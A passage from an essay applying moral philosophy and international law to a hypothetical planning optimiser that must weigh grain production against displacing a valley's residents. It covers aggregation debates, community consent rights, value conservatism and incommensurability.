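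The philosopher John Taurek argued against adding up different people's losses in a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* In his example, a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek said that he would toss a coin, to give all six an equal chance. He reasoned that if the five died, each would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. "It is the loss to the individual that matters to me", he wrote (quoted in Lawlor, 2006, *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*).

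Derek Parfit, another philosopher, replied that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to each person. But *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) shows that equal weight does not settle the dispute. Muñoz compares Parfit's rule to a majority vote and Taurek's to a vote in which everyone has a veto. Both rules treat people equally, since swapping two people's names changes nothing. Parfit also needs the assumption that one more person on either side breaks a tie, and Taurek can reject that without treating anyone as less important. Muñoz adds that Taurek did not think the rescuer had to toss the coin. Taurek thought the rescuer could save either group, but could not let someone die for no reason.

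So supporters of Plan A cannot rely on the slogan that each person counts once. They have to defend adding up people's needs separately, and probably their best argument is that refusing to add looks odd when the numbers are large. Few people would toss a coin to decide between helping David and helping five million others. Lawlor takes a middle view, in which numbers matter but giving people an equal chance also has some value, so a coin toss might be right between a million people and a million and one.

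Taurek also imagined that David owned the drug, and he thought it outrageous to tell David to give it up because the others outnumbered him. Lawlor answers that this shows that ownership matters, but not that numbers don't. If the six were lost in the wilderness and found the drug in a first-aid kit, David might well think it selfish to demand all of it. Much of the disagreement about the valley is about which case it resembles. Someone who regards settlement patterns as accidents sees the land as like the drug found in the first-aid kit, while the residents see it as like the drug David owned.

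T. M. Scanlon illustrated the worry about small gains with an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thought the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything nearly as serious. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage during that year's tournament and doubted, with some irony, that it reflected commonly held moral convictions.

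The valley's residents could still have to move even if people's claims are not added together. A person who would starve without the grain has a stronger claim than any single resident has to stay at home, so comparing people only one against one would require moving all 5,000 residents to save one life. Scanlon, however, allowed numbers to count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

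### Adding only comparable claims

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned this idea into a rule. He thinks we should save a large enough number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but that no number of very minor harms can outweigh the death. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The planner then chooses the option that satisfies the largest total of the claims that count.

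*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) later offered a test for "strong enough", which is whether a person could permissibly put their own claim ahead of the stranger's. Someone may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia even though a stranger will die, but may not do so to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent agreed with both conclusions and only 4 per cent thought that enough cases of either condition would outweigh the death. Most respondents were philosophy students or philosophers, so the results are better evidence of the rule's appeal to people who have thought about such cases than of its appeal to the public.

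Under this rule, the two descriptions of the valley's grain can lead to opposite plans. If the grain keeps 40,000 people alive, their claims are stronger than the residents' and outnumber them eight to one, so the rule favours Plan A. If it closes 280,000 shortfalls of 300 kilocalories a day, the agency has to ask whether a person could permissibly insist on those calories when a stranger would lose their home and village as a result. If so, there are 56 such claims for each resident, and the rule may still favour Plan A. If not, the claims count for nothing, however many there are.

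Some of these descriptions are truer than others, because who would receive the grain is a matter of fact. But the agency may not know this when it writes the objective, and some descriptions make the benefit look smaller than it is. A daily shortfall of 300 kilocalories can damage a person's health over several years, but it looks like a nuisance if only one day is counted. Scanlon (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that when we judge a principle, we should count everything that living under it does to a person, including small effects that build up over many occasions. This is a reason to use the longer period. The same reasoning applies to the residents' losses, so the agency should compare years of hunger with years away from home.

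Risk complicates the comparison further. Suppose each of the 280,000 shortfalls carries a one in a thousand chance of death. Each person's risk is small, but about 280 people will die. Some philosophers who want to limit how harms to different people are added together would still refuse to weigh the many small risks against one person's certain and serious harm. An aggregationist finds this hard to accept, since the 280 people will die whether or not anyone can identify them in advance. People's intuitions about such risks are also unreliable. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) compares two stories in which five million people each run a small risk of dying, and suggests that readers tend to treat the risk as zero in one and exaggerate it in the other, where the danger is a poisonous gas.

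The valley also differs from these rescue cases in a way that favours the residents, because the agency itself would cause the harm by moving people, whereas Voorhoeve discusses only public action against naturally occurring harms. Most people who would save five patients before one would not let a hospital kill a healthy man to save five with his organs. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) points out that these judgements are compatible, because someone can add up all claims when deciding whom to help and still forbid certain ways of helping. An agency could therefore distribute grain on strictly utilitarian grounds but refuse to obtain it by force.

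Scanlon explains such limits in a way that a utilitarian could partly accept. If people had to give up an organ whenever somebody else would gain more years from it, those who received one could never count on keeping it. Everyone has reason to want secure possession, and John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, thought security an especially important part of well-being. By the same reasoning, if farmers lose their fields whenever someone else could grow more, the people resettled elsewhere are not safe either. This argument is weaker for hungry people who own no land, since they would gain from the transfers and have little to lose.

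### Inconsistencies in the limited views

The main aggregationist reply is that rules for adding up only some claims fail when a group contains people with different needs, as most hungry populations do. Tomlin uses three harms: death, severe impairment and mild impairment. He assumes that mild impairment is close enough to severe impairment to count against it but not close enough to death, and that ten claims at one level outweigh one at the next level up. A lifeboat crew can save 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, and sets off towards the 100. Then it learns that a dying person is with them. If claims count only when they are close enough in strength to the strongest one present, the 100 mild claims no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, so the crew must turn round because the dying person's presence has made the first group less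 worth saving.

The same thing can happen in the valley. If losing one's home is a severe harm and a food shortfall is a mild one, then on Tomlin's ratios 50,000 shortfalls match 5,000 lost homes. The 280,000 shortfalls outweigh the lost homes, so the agency chooses Plan A. Then it discovers that 100 of the recipients would die without the grain. The other shortfalls stop counting, and 5,000 lost homes outweigh 100 deaths. Learning that the scheme would save lives therefore leads the agency to cancel it.

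Comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the opposing side avoids this problem but creates another. In one example, a dying person is on one side and ten severely impaired people are on the other, and the ten have a slightly stronger combined claim. One mildly impaired person then joins the dying person's side, and a billion mildly impaired people join the other. The one mild claim counts because it is compared with severe impairment, but the billion don't count because they are compared with death. The rule may then favour the dying person's side. This breaks the principle that equal claims deserve equal consideration, which people on both sides of the debate accept. Tomlin tried two repairs, found that each failed in a further case, and doubted that any rule could solve both problems.

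*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) uses hospital wards to restate a related dilemma that the philosopher Joe Horton presented in 2018. On some limited views, a hospital that was about to help one ward must switch to another after the first ward receives more patients with worse conditions. Hart agrees that this result is devastating but thinks a careful rule can avoid it. Limited views cannot avoid the other result, which is that merging two decisions can reverse them. Considered separately, five people about to lose a limb outweigh one death, and a thousand people about to lose a finger outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. If the hospital merges the two decisions, the death and the paraplegias together must win. Hart finds this tolerable because claims can affect each other when combined, much as a football team can beat one whose players are individually better.

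That defence is reasonable for a philosopher but awkward for a planning agency, because an optimiser could make one choice when it plans two districts separately and the opposite choice when it plans them together, although nobody's needs have changed. Decisions over time raise a similar problem. Horton later argued that limited adding gives unacceptable results in a series of risky choices. Wu replied in *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) that the conflict arises even without risk, and that it rests on mistaken principles about successive choices. Even if Wu is right, an agency that issues a new plan every year would have to decide which decisions to treat as a single choice.

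Full aggregation avoids these difficulties because it counts every claim in every plan, and the total is the same however decisions are grouped. But its supporters have to accept that enough slightly cheaper loaves could justify emptying the valley. They can reply that this case is far-fetched because the grain in Plan A is meant for people who are short of food, though that reply depends on the grain reaching them.

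## The case for a community's right to continue and to refuse

People who defend a right to refuse think the planning agency may use the valley only if the people who live there agree, and that it should find out whether they do before it compares harvests with losses. They give three reasons: a culture supplies the options its members choose among, people have reason to keep what they value even when something better could replace it, and a people has authority over its own land. These reasons protect different communities, and they don't all support a veto.

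### Culture and choice

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher whose liberal theory of minority rights is the most influential according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), starts with the individual. He argues that people need a good range of options to direct their own lives, and that cultures are "contexts of choice" that make those options meaningful. In a village where everyone knows what herding involves, a person can seriously aspire to take over an uncle's herd. If that person moves to the city, they may have more jobs to choose from but little idea which would make a good life. Kymlicka adds that a culture gives people a secure sense of who they are, so their self-respect depends partly on whether others respect the group.

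Kymlicka then argues from equality. No state can be neutral between cultures, because it has to pick a language for its schools and a calendar for its holidays. People born into a minority therefore face a disadvantage they did not choose, and he thinks the majority should share the burden of correcting it. He gives the strongest rights, including self-government, to Indigenous peoples and national minorities, because larger states absorbed them by force, and weaker rights to immigrants, because they chose to move.

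How far this argument protects the valley depends on what would survive elsewhere. If its residents are the last speakers of a language, clearing the valley could destroy the culture their children would have drawn on. But a family that moves keeps most of its options if two million people in the next districts speak the same language and farm the same way. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people need cultural materials but can build good lives with materials from several cultures. Kymlicka answers that people have a claim to their own culture. That seems right about language at least, since few members of a majority would agree to swap theirs.

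Kymlicka's appeal to bad luck also supports the claims of people who need the food. A child born to a landless family in a hungry district did not choose her circumstances either, so anyone who wants society to correct unchosen disadvantages has to count hers too. His argument supports a minority's strong claim to fair treatment, but it cannot easily support a right for the residents that holds regardless of who goes hungry.

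### Attachment to what already exists

If the agency offered every family in the valley a better house and better land, many people would still feel that the families would lose something. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended this reaction in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) as a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of a fine statue. Someone who happily destroys it to make a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

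Nebel thinks Cohen's principle explains too much. It would give people reason to keep a sandcastle for ever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. It also gives no reason to restore what somebody has already destroyed. This is a serious gap for a community whose land a government took forty years ago, because the plantation there now may be valuable too.

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, ties the reason to preserve something to the people who value it. As Nebel explains his view, valuing something involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that does not exist yet. The residents can therefore love their village but not yet the new town, however good it may turn out to be. Scheffler does not think everyone has to care about every valuable thing, so a planner who has never seen the valley may have no such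 reason of her own. Her reason to protect it would have to be respect for the residents. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler also argues that the wish to preserve what we value gives us one of our strongest reasons to care about people who will live after us, which fits the way many farmers talk about keeping land for their grandchildren.

The bias has a limited size. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, writes the condition for replacing x with y as

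y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y stand for the value of each thing and Δ(x) is the extra protection that x gets because it exists. If the village is worth 50 on some scale and the bias adds 20, a new town worth 60 does not justify the move but one worth 75 does. Bader's objection is that the new town will also exist once people live in it. Beforehand, the agency compares 60 with 70 and leaves the village alone. Afterwards, it compares 80 with 70 and seems to have reason to be glad it moved everyone. An official could defend almost any resettlement in this way, by predicting that the next generation will feel at home.

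If enough value can outweigh a bias in favour of existing things, the bias is one more weight in the calculation, and utilitarians can accept most of it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on the pain of breaking an attachment, which a utilitarian would already count among the residents' losses. Bader himself suggests that existing things have a status that others must respect, rather than just extra value. That would support a constraint, but a defender still has to explain whom the agency wrongs when it ignores a village's status.

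### Authority over land

On the political argument, the agency wrongs a people by deciding something that was theirs to decide. A people that governed a territory before the present state existed, and never agreed to give it up, keeps a say over it whatever outsiders think of its culture. It keeps that authority in full even if residents have bought tractors and forgotten the old songs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many defenders of Indigenous sovereignty argue from this history of conquest and dispossession, not from what a culture does for its members.

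In a related argument from the republican tradition in philosophy, Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody has arbitrary power to interfere with their choices, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is the slave of a kind master. If an agency may clear any village whenever its optimiser finds a better use for the land, even the villages it leaves alone depend on its goodwill. This argument applies to all residents, Indigenous or not. But it doesn't by itself give anyone a veto, because strict rules and an independent court might be enough to remove the arbitrary power.

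### What the law requires

International law comes closest to giving a community a veto when a government wants to move Indigenous people. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to four, and the four opponents (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) later endorsed it. Article 10 forbids forcible removal and allows relocation only with free, prior and informed consent. It also requires agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return.

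Under Article 32, which covers projects that affect Indigenous land more generally, states are to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments read this as a duty to try to get consent. If the valley's residents were Indigenous, the 1,000 people whom Plan B would move could therefore rely on a stricter rule than neighbours who kept their houses but lost their fields. Article 46 permits limits on all these rights only if they are based in law and strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or to meet a democratic society's most compelling needs.

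The declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, although some have written it into national law and courts cite it. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, from 1989, is a treaty, and it binds the roughly two dozen countries that have ratified it, most of them in Latin America. Its Article 16 also calls for consent to relocation, but it gives communities weaker protection than the declaration does, because a government that cannot get consent may go ahead after a procedure set out in national law, with a public inquiry where appropriate.

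Two cases have narrowed the difference. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), a dispute over logging and mining concessions, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that large projects with a major impact on the Saramaka's territory needed their consent. That judgment binds Suriname and guides other countries that accept the court's authority. In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009), wells that Peru had drilled to supply a coastal city had dried out the pastures of Aymara llama herders. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of the herders' right to their culture, and said that a measure with such effects required their consent and must not endanger the community's survival. The committee's findings carry less force than a court's judgment, but the treaty it interprets, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is binding.

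Peasants in general have less protection. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on the Rights of Peasants and Other People Working in Rural Areas, by 121 votes to eight with 54 abstentions. Under Article 17, peasants have a right to land and states should prohibit arbitrary and unlawful evictions. Under Article 2, states should consult peasants and seek their support before taking decisions that affect them, but the declaration does not require their consent.

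The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which binds more than 170 countries, supports both the hungry and the residents. It recognises a right to adequate food and to freedom from hunger, and states must work towards the full right with the maximum of their available resources. Article 11 also requires them to improve food production and reform farming systems so as to use natural resources efficiently, which a minister could quote in support of Plan A. But under Article 1, no people may "be deprived of its own means of subsistence". The residents have a right to food as well, and nothing in the covenant entitles a hungry family to grain from one particular valley.

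These duties fall on governments, which remain responsible for any plan they adopt. A company that sells the optimiser has to respect a consent rule only if national law, its contract or a lender's conditions require it.

### Food sovereignty and farming by algorithm

Farmers' movements wanted more than protection from removal. At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, La Via Campesina, an international movement of peasant organisations, put forward food sovereignty, which it then defined as the right of each nation to maintain its own capacity to produce basic foods. A government could have cited that wording to justify clearing the valley, since the scheme would increase national production. Five hundred delegates from more than 80 countries met at Sélingué in Mali in 2007 and adopted the Nyéléni declaration, which instead gives "peoples" the right to healthy and culturally appropriate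 food and the right to define their own food and farming systems.

The new wording helps the valley's farmers but doesn't settle their dispute with the people who would eat the grain. The declaration puts those who produce, distribute and consume food at the centre of policy. The hungry are consumers too, and it has no rule for which group prevails when they disagree. The 2018 peasants' declaration later included the right to determine one's own food system. By 2020, at least seven countries had food sovereignty in their constitutions or laws.

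The movement now also worries that AI could leave farmers with their land but without control over what they grow on it. The International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), a think tank that campaigns for small-scale and ecological farming, argued this in its February 2026 report *Head in the Cloud*. Technology companies and agribusinesses increasingly supply the software that recommends seeds, chemicals and planting decisions. Pat Mooney, who contributed to the report, argued that algorithms trained on global data favour widely traded crops, according to Grocery Gazette's *Tech giants accused of reshaping global crop choices through AI farming tools* (2026). IPES-Food's press release, which appears in Third World Network's *Challenging the false promise of digital agriculture* (2026), warned that these systems lock farms into single crops that need many purchased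 inputs. The HLPE-FSN panel shares this concern, as do crop scientists in the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Lim Li Ching, the lead author, added that farmers who join a company's platform find it hard to leave without losing their own data. The agrochemical company Bayer replied that digital tools raise productivity, reduce risk and leave farmers free to choose, as SciDev.Net reported in *Big tech 'leave poor farmers sidelined' in AI revolution* (2026). Bayer sells such tools, so its assurance about free choice is weak evidence on its own, but its point about productivity has support elsewhere. In 2025, 154 Nobel and World Food Prize laureates called for large leaps in food production and for AI policies to help achieve them. Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced 'Precision Agriculture' and AI* reports their appeal, along with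 Lim Li Ching's concession that new technology could be critical to producing more food. It also cites a review that found the environmental claims for precision farming poorly supported, which weakens the environmental argument for the tools but not the argument from yields.

Some of the best results come from tools that work on small farms. *How a small Maharashtra town taught the world a lesson* (Lad) describes a pilot on 10,000 Indian sugarcane farms that doubled yields and cut water use by 40 to 50 per cent, though gains of 15 to 20 per cent are more typical of AI projects. In 2025, India also sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers at less than half a US cent each. *Weather Forecasts* (Innovation Commission, 2025) reports that, in randomised trials, farmers acted on accurate forecasts, with benefits of up to 141 dollars per farmer.

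IPES-Food's argument is much stronger against crop-recommendation software from a seed seller than against a rain forecast, which does not push anyone towards maize. Sugarcane, though, is the sort of commodity crop the panel has in mind, and a doubled yield gives a farmer a good reason to plant more of it. Public tools can also collect the data that a central planner would need. Kerala's state platform, which advises farmers on sowing and crop disease, already holds data on more than 3 million farmers and maps of 1.1 million hectares of crops, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). IPES-Food wants farmers to be able to refuse a technology or withdraw from it later, according to Knowledge4Policy's summary of its recommendations, *Head In The Cloud* (2026). A farmer could then use the weather alerts without remaining in the planner's data permanently.

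### How to write a right into an optimiser

A weight cannot express a right to refuse, because enough food will always outweigh it. The earlier weight of 6 tonnes per person moved was enough to rule out Plan B. If better seed raised that plan's extra grain by a fifth, to 6,307 tonnes, the optimiser would choose it, although the 1,000 people who would have to move had given the same answer both times. A constraint that consent can lift avoids this:

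maximise F(p), subject to M(i, p) = 0 or C(i, p) = 1 for every community i

Here F(p) is the food that plan p produces. M(i, p) is the number of people in community i who would have to move or give up land under plan p. C(i, p) is 1 if the community has agreed to p and 0 if it has refused or has not answered. Agreement to Plan B does not count as agreement to Plan A.

The agency cannot fill in C until it has a plan to show people, so it has to work in rounds. It uses the optimiser to produce a plan, the communities answer by whatever procedure they accept, and the agency runs the optimiser again with those answers fixed. Training a model on past answers to predict who will agree would be quicker, but it would not obtain anyone's consent, and its predictions will be least reliable for a village with unusual reasons to stay.

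A worse problem arises if the optimiser also allocates water, roads and clinics. Residents are more likely to agree to leave a village after its clinic closes, so a plan that closes the clinic first could score highest, even if nobody intended this. For consent to be free, the agency needs another constraint to prevent this, such as one under which a community that refuses to leave keeps at least the services and water it has now.

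### When refusal leaves other people hungry

The right is hardest to defend when the residents refuse, the land stays as it is, and 40,000 people elsewhere go without the rations it could have supplied.

Defenders can question whether the refusal is what keeps those people hungry. At the earlier price of 200 dollars a tonne, 8,760 tonnes of grain costs 1,752,000 dollars a year, or about 44 dollars for each person fed. Transport might double that. In a country with 20 million taxpayers, the bill comes to between 9 and 18 cents each. If the government can pay and chooses not to, the hunger results at least as much from that choice as from the residents' refusal, and it is hard to see why 5,000 farmers should give up their homes to save each taxpayer that amount. The agency can use an optimiser to search for the cheapest way to feed the same people while keeping the valley as it is.

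Sometimes there is no other way, such as when a poor country has no foreign currency or its neighbours have banned grain exports. Even then, a right to refuse removal doesn't free the residents from all duties to outsiders. They may have to let a canal cross their fields, rent out idle land or sell their surplus at an ordinary price. They could also produce more where they are. If the valley now harvests 2 tonnes per hectare, which is common for maize in sub-Saharan Africa, a 20 per cent gain from better farming advice would add 1,168 tonnes, enough for about 5,300 full rations. That is well short of 40,000, and the residents may need some of it themselves, so a conflict remains.

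Most defenders accept that the right gives way at some point, and few would let a refusal block a plan that would save thousands of lives. An agency could set a threshold, for instance by allowing an override when a plan prevents at least one death for every ten people moved. For Plan A the threshold would be 500 deaths. Raising the forecast from 499 to 501 would then remove the whole community's protection, so an official who wants the land has a strong incentive to inflate it.

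The test of strict necessity in Article 46 suggests further conditions that would make the threshold harder to abuse. The food must prevent deaths or serious illness, and there must be no other source. An independent body should check the forecast. The agency must also take as little as possible for as short a time as possible, so one year's famine might justify requisitioning a harvest but not a permanent removal. These conditions would exclude most grain schemes as a response to an emergency because they take years to build. Chronic hunger is a harder case because a slow scheme could relieve it, but the government would usually also have time to look for other land.

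### Whether money can lift a refusal

Residents who agree to leave in return for payment have still consented. They set the price under the consent rule, whereas if the optimiser only puts a weight on community continuity, the agency sets it, much as a court does in a compulsory purchase. Article 10 requires both consent and compensation, so a government cannot pay compensation instead of obtaining consent.

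With grain at 200 dollars a tonne, the agency could offer each resident up to 350 dollars a year without Plan A making a loss. If residents each ask for 400, the plan loses money. If they refuse any sum, they may be bargaining, as an economist might suspect, or they may value the place as the particular place it is and not want a substitute, including money, as Cohen and Scheffler suggest.

Payment raises two doubts about consent. Desperate people may accept too little, a problem the Kaldor-Hicks test shares, so a fair offer must add to the help they are already entitled to. Parents would also be selling something their children expected to inherit. A twenty-year lease with a right to return would partly address this, although concrete canals might cover the land by then.

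### Farming villages that are not Indigenous

A village of the majority culture can lose just as much as an Indigenous one. Its residents may have farmed the same fields for three centuries, and Cohen's and Scheffler's arguments apply fully to them. The political theorist Anna Stilz goes further in *Occupancy Rights and the Wrong of Removal* (2013), arguing that people build their work, friendships and plans around where they live, which gives them a right to stay there whatever their ethnicity.

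The case for a special Indigenous veto therefore rests mainly on history and power. States took Indigenous peoples' land without agreement, and those peoples are often too few to win a vote about it. The government acts on behalf of a public that includes farmers from the majority, and it may compulsorily purchase their land for a railway if it follows fair rules. The distinction is reasonable but does not fit every group. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery, so they were not in Suriname before colonisation. The court still gave them the protection it gives Indigenous peoples, because they have their own customs and a close relationship with their territory. Poor farmers from the majority may also have very little influence, even though they can vote. IPES-Food would extend free, prior and informed consent to farmers in general, though its proposal concerns technologies,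 not relocation.

Unequal protection matters more when an optimiser makes the plan. If an Indigenous village's refusal is a hard constraint but the continuity of other villages is only a weight, the optimiser will tend to get its extra tonnes of food from the other villages. Each refusal then makes it more likely that the plan will move people who have no right to refuse and may be just as poor. An agency that gives some communities a veto should therefore give the continuity of the rest a high weight, and probably also cap the number of people it may move from any one place.

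## The case that food and continuity have no common measure

Giving the villages a high weight but no veto still requires a particular number, and value pluralists doubt that any number is correct. Isaiah Berlin argued in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that some of the greatest goods cannot exist together, so "every choice may entail an irreparable loss". He thought people still had to choose. A society may have to curtail liberty to feed the hungry, for example, but the food does not restore that liberty. On this view, the agency might be right to choose Plan A, but the residents would still have lost something that the grain cannot compensate for.

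### No common unit, no ranking, and parity

Pluralists' least controversial claim about such choices is that food security and community continuity have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the idea to Greek geometry. No unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Ruth Chang makes the same point about values in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection, where she writes that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. An agency that cannot measure a village's continuity in tonnes of food can therefore still judge that it should not displace the village to gain a sack of grain.

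Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, made the stronger claim that some options cannot be ranked. In his example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career is better, but they are not equally good. If Plans A and C are like this, the agency cannot discover which is better, however much research it pays for, because neither is.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can still be compared, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo were both supremely creative, but in such different ways that it seems wrong to call them equal. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hack, each slightly worse than the last. Mozart was clearly more creative than the hack. One small step up the line surely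 cannot make a comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor on it, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap being a heap, and that "comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap".

The difference between Raz and Chang affects what the agency may do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that people may flip a coin between options they cannot compare, but that parity itself never makes a coin toss permissible.

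Some options seem incomparable only because nobody has specified the respect in which to compare them. Chang points out that every comparison needs one, and that cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. Plan A is better than Plan C as a source of grain but worse as a way of keeping villages together. It is still hard to say which is better as a policy for everyone it affects.

### Ten more tonnes

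If neither plan is better, the agency might conclude that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument, which Raz and several other philosophers have used, challenges that conclusion:

1. Neither Plan A nor Plan C is better than the other.
2. Better seed adds 10 tonnes a year to Plan A. Call this Plan A+. It is better than Plan A.
3. Plan A+ is still not better than Plan C.
4. If A and C had been equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C. So they were not equally good.

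A single weight cannot reproduce this pattern. Plans A and C tie only if the agency is willing to give up exactly 8,760 ÷ 5,000 = 1.752 tonnes a year to spare one person from moving. At that weight, the extra 10 tonnes puts Plan A+ ahead of Plan C, so all 5,000 people have to move.

A utilitarian will object to the third step. Ten tonnes is a year's ration for about 46 people, and someone whose view of the valley doesn't change when 46 more people can eat may not be taking them seriously. The pluralist can answer that she does take them seriously, since she agrees that A+ is better than A. She denies only that the plans in the first comparison were so evenly matched that 46 more rations must decide between them. But the argument won't persuade someone who rejects the first step because they think one of the plans is plainly better.

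Hesitation can also come from ignorance. Chang answers this objection with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, based only on which tastes better to the person choosing. Someone who has tried both knows everything relevant and may still find neither better, even after the cook improves the pie with cream. The example rules out ignorance because people are the authority on their own tastes, but nobody has that authority over whether hunger matters more than the loss of a village, so a planner who hesitates may not know the answer.

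The English philosopher John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. In a middle zone, he argues, it is neither true nor false that one option is better. His argument relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples, but other philosophers defend the vagueness view because it needs no new relation such as parity. The dispute matters much less for the software than the literature might suggest, because Raz, Chang and Broome all give the agency reason to distrust a precise weight. If a correct weight exists but nobody knows it, the agency still has no grounds for entering 1.752.

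### What people refuse to trade

Psychologists have found that many people refuse to trade certain things for money. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these "protected values" and found that people who held one often thought violating it was equally wrong whether the damage was large or small. A fixed penalty for each person moved cannot represent that view, because it makes moving two people twice as bad as moving one.

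In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a sick boy or save the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they approved of long deliberation. The valley could look like the first case if the agency talks about revenue from grain, which sets money against homes, or like the second if it talks about hungry families, which sets one grave need against another.

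These experiments have limits. Atran and Axelrod note in *Reframing Sacred Values* that such work commonly relied on American college students who had volunteered. Participants also lost nothing by refusing. Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people withdrew an absolute refusal after thinking about possible exceptions, and some researchers called such values "pseudosacred".

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with far more at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the proposed compromises, but some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent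 of the refugees.

The team randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the compromise, such as giving up 99 per cent of the West Bank and Gaza. The second added a material benefit, such as Israel paying each Palestinian family 1,000 dollars a year for ten years, or the United States paying Israel a billion dollars a year for a century. The third added no money, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

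The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions reduced both among absolutists. One such concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among Palestinian students, although it did not make them more confident that the deal would work.

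Scott Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reported that material offers also backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, including over issues that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. He did that research with Ginges and Medin, two of his co-authors on the 2007 experiments, so it extends the finding but does not independently replicate it.

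The settlers are the closest parallel to the valley, because many of them would have lost their homes under the deal. Even so, fewer than half were absolutists. If the valley's residents divide similarly, the payment of up to 350 dollars a year considered earlier could persuade one household and insult the next. Recognising the residents' title, or apologising for an earlier eviction, might do more to make an agreement possible. But an agency that apologises only because apologies make people easier to move is manipulating them.

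None of this proves that land and money have no common measure. A person who would never sell may rank the land above any sum of money. Raz discussed the similar indignation people feel when someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. He thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, agrees that most people would indignantly refuse money for a friend, but disputes his explanation, suggesting that they may be indignant because friendship is so obviously better than money.

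### Planning without a single weight

An agency can set a minimum, or floor, for each good. Suppose a plan must add at least 5,000 tonnes of food a year and let at least 4,000 residents stay. Only Plan B meets both floors. The agency can defend the food floor by counting the people with no other source of food, and the resident floor by asking how many residents a village needs to keep its school and irrigation channels going. Neither calculation needs an exchange rate between food and continuity. But if the food floor rises to 6,000 tonnes, no plan meets both. The software should then report the conflict, because lowering a floor is a value judgement that the agency should make openly.

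Another method is lexical ranking, in which one good takes priority and the other only breaks ties. The philosopher James Griffin called the extreme version "trumping", in which any amount of one good, however small, outranks any amount of the other. If food trumped continuity, the agency would move everyone out of the valley to gain a kilogram of grain. Griffin's milder version gives one good priority only up to a point, so the agency might put food first until nobody starves and then move as few people as possible.

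Suppose 24,000 people would otherwise starve, and Plan B can feed exactly that many. If one more person were starving, Plan B would fall short and the rule would select Plan D, which moves 3,000 people for 6,500 tonnes and which no single weight could select. The rule would then move 2,000 more residents to feed one more person, which is absurd if the agency can buy that person's grain elsewhere.

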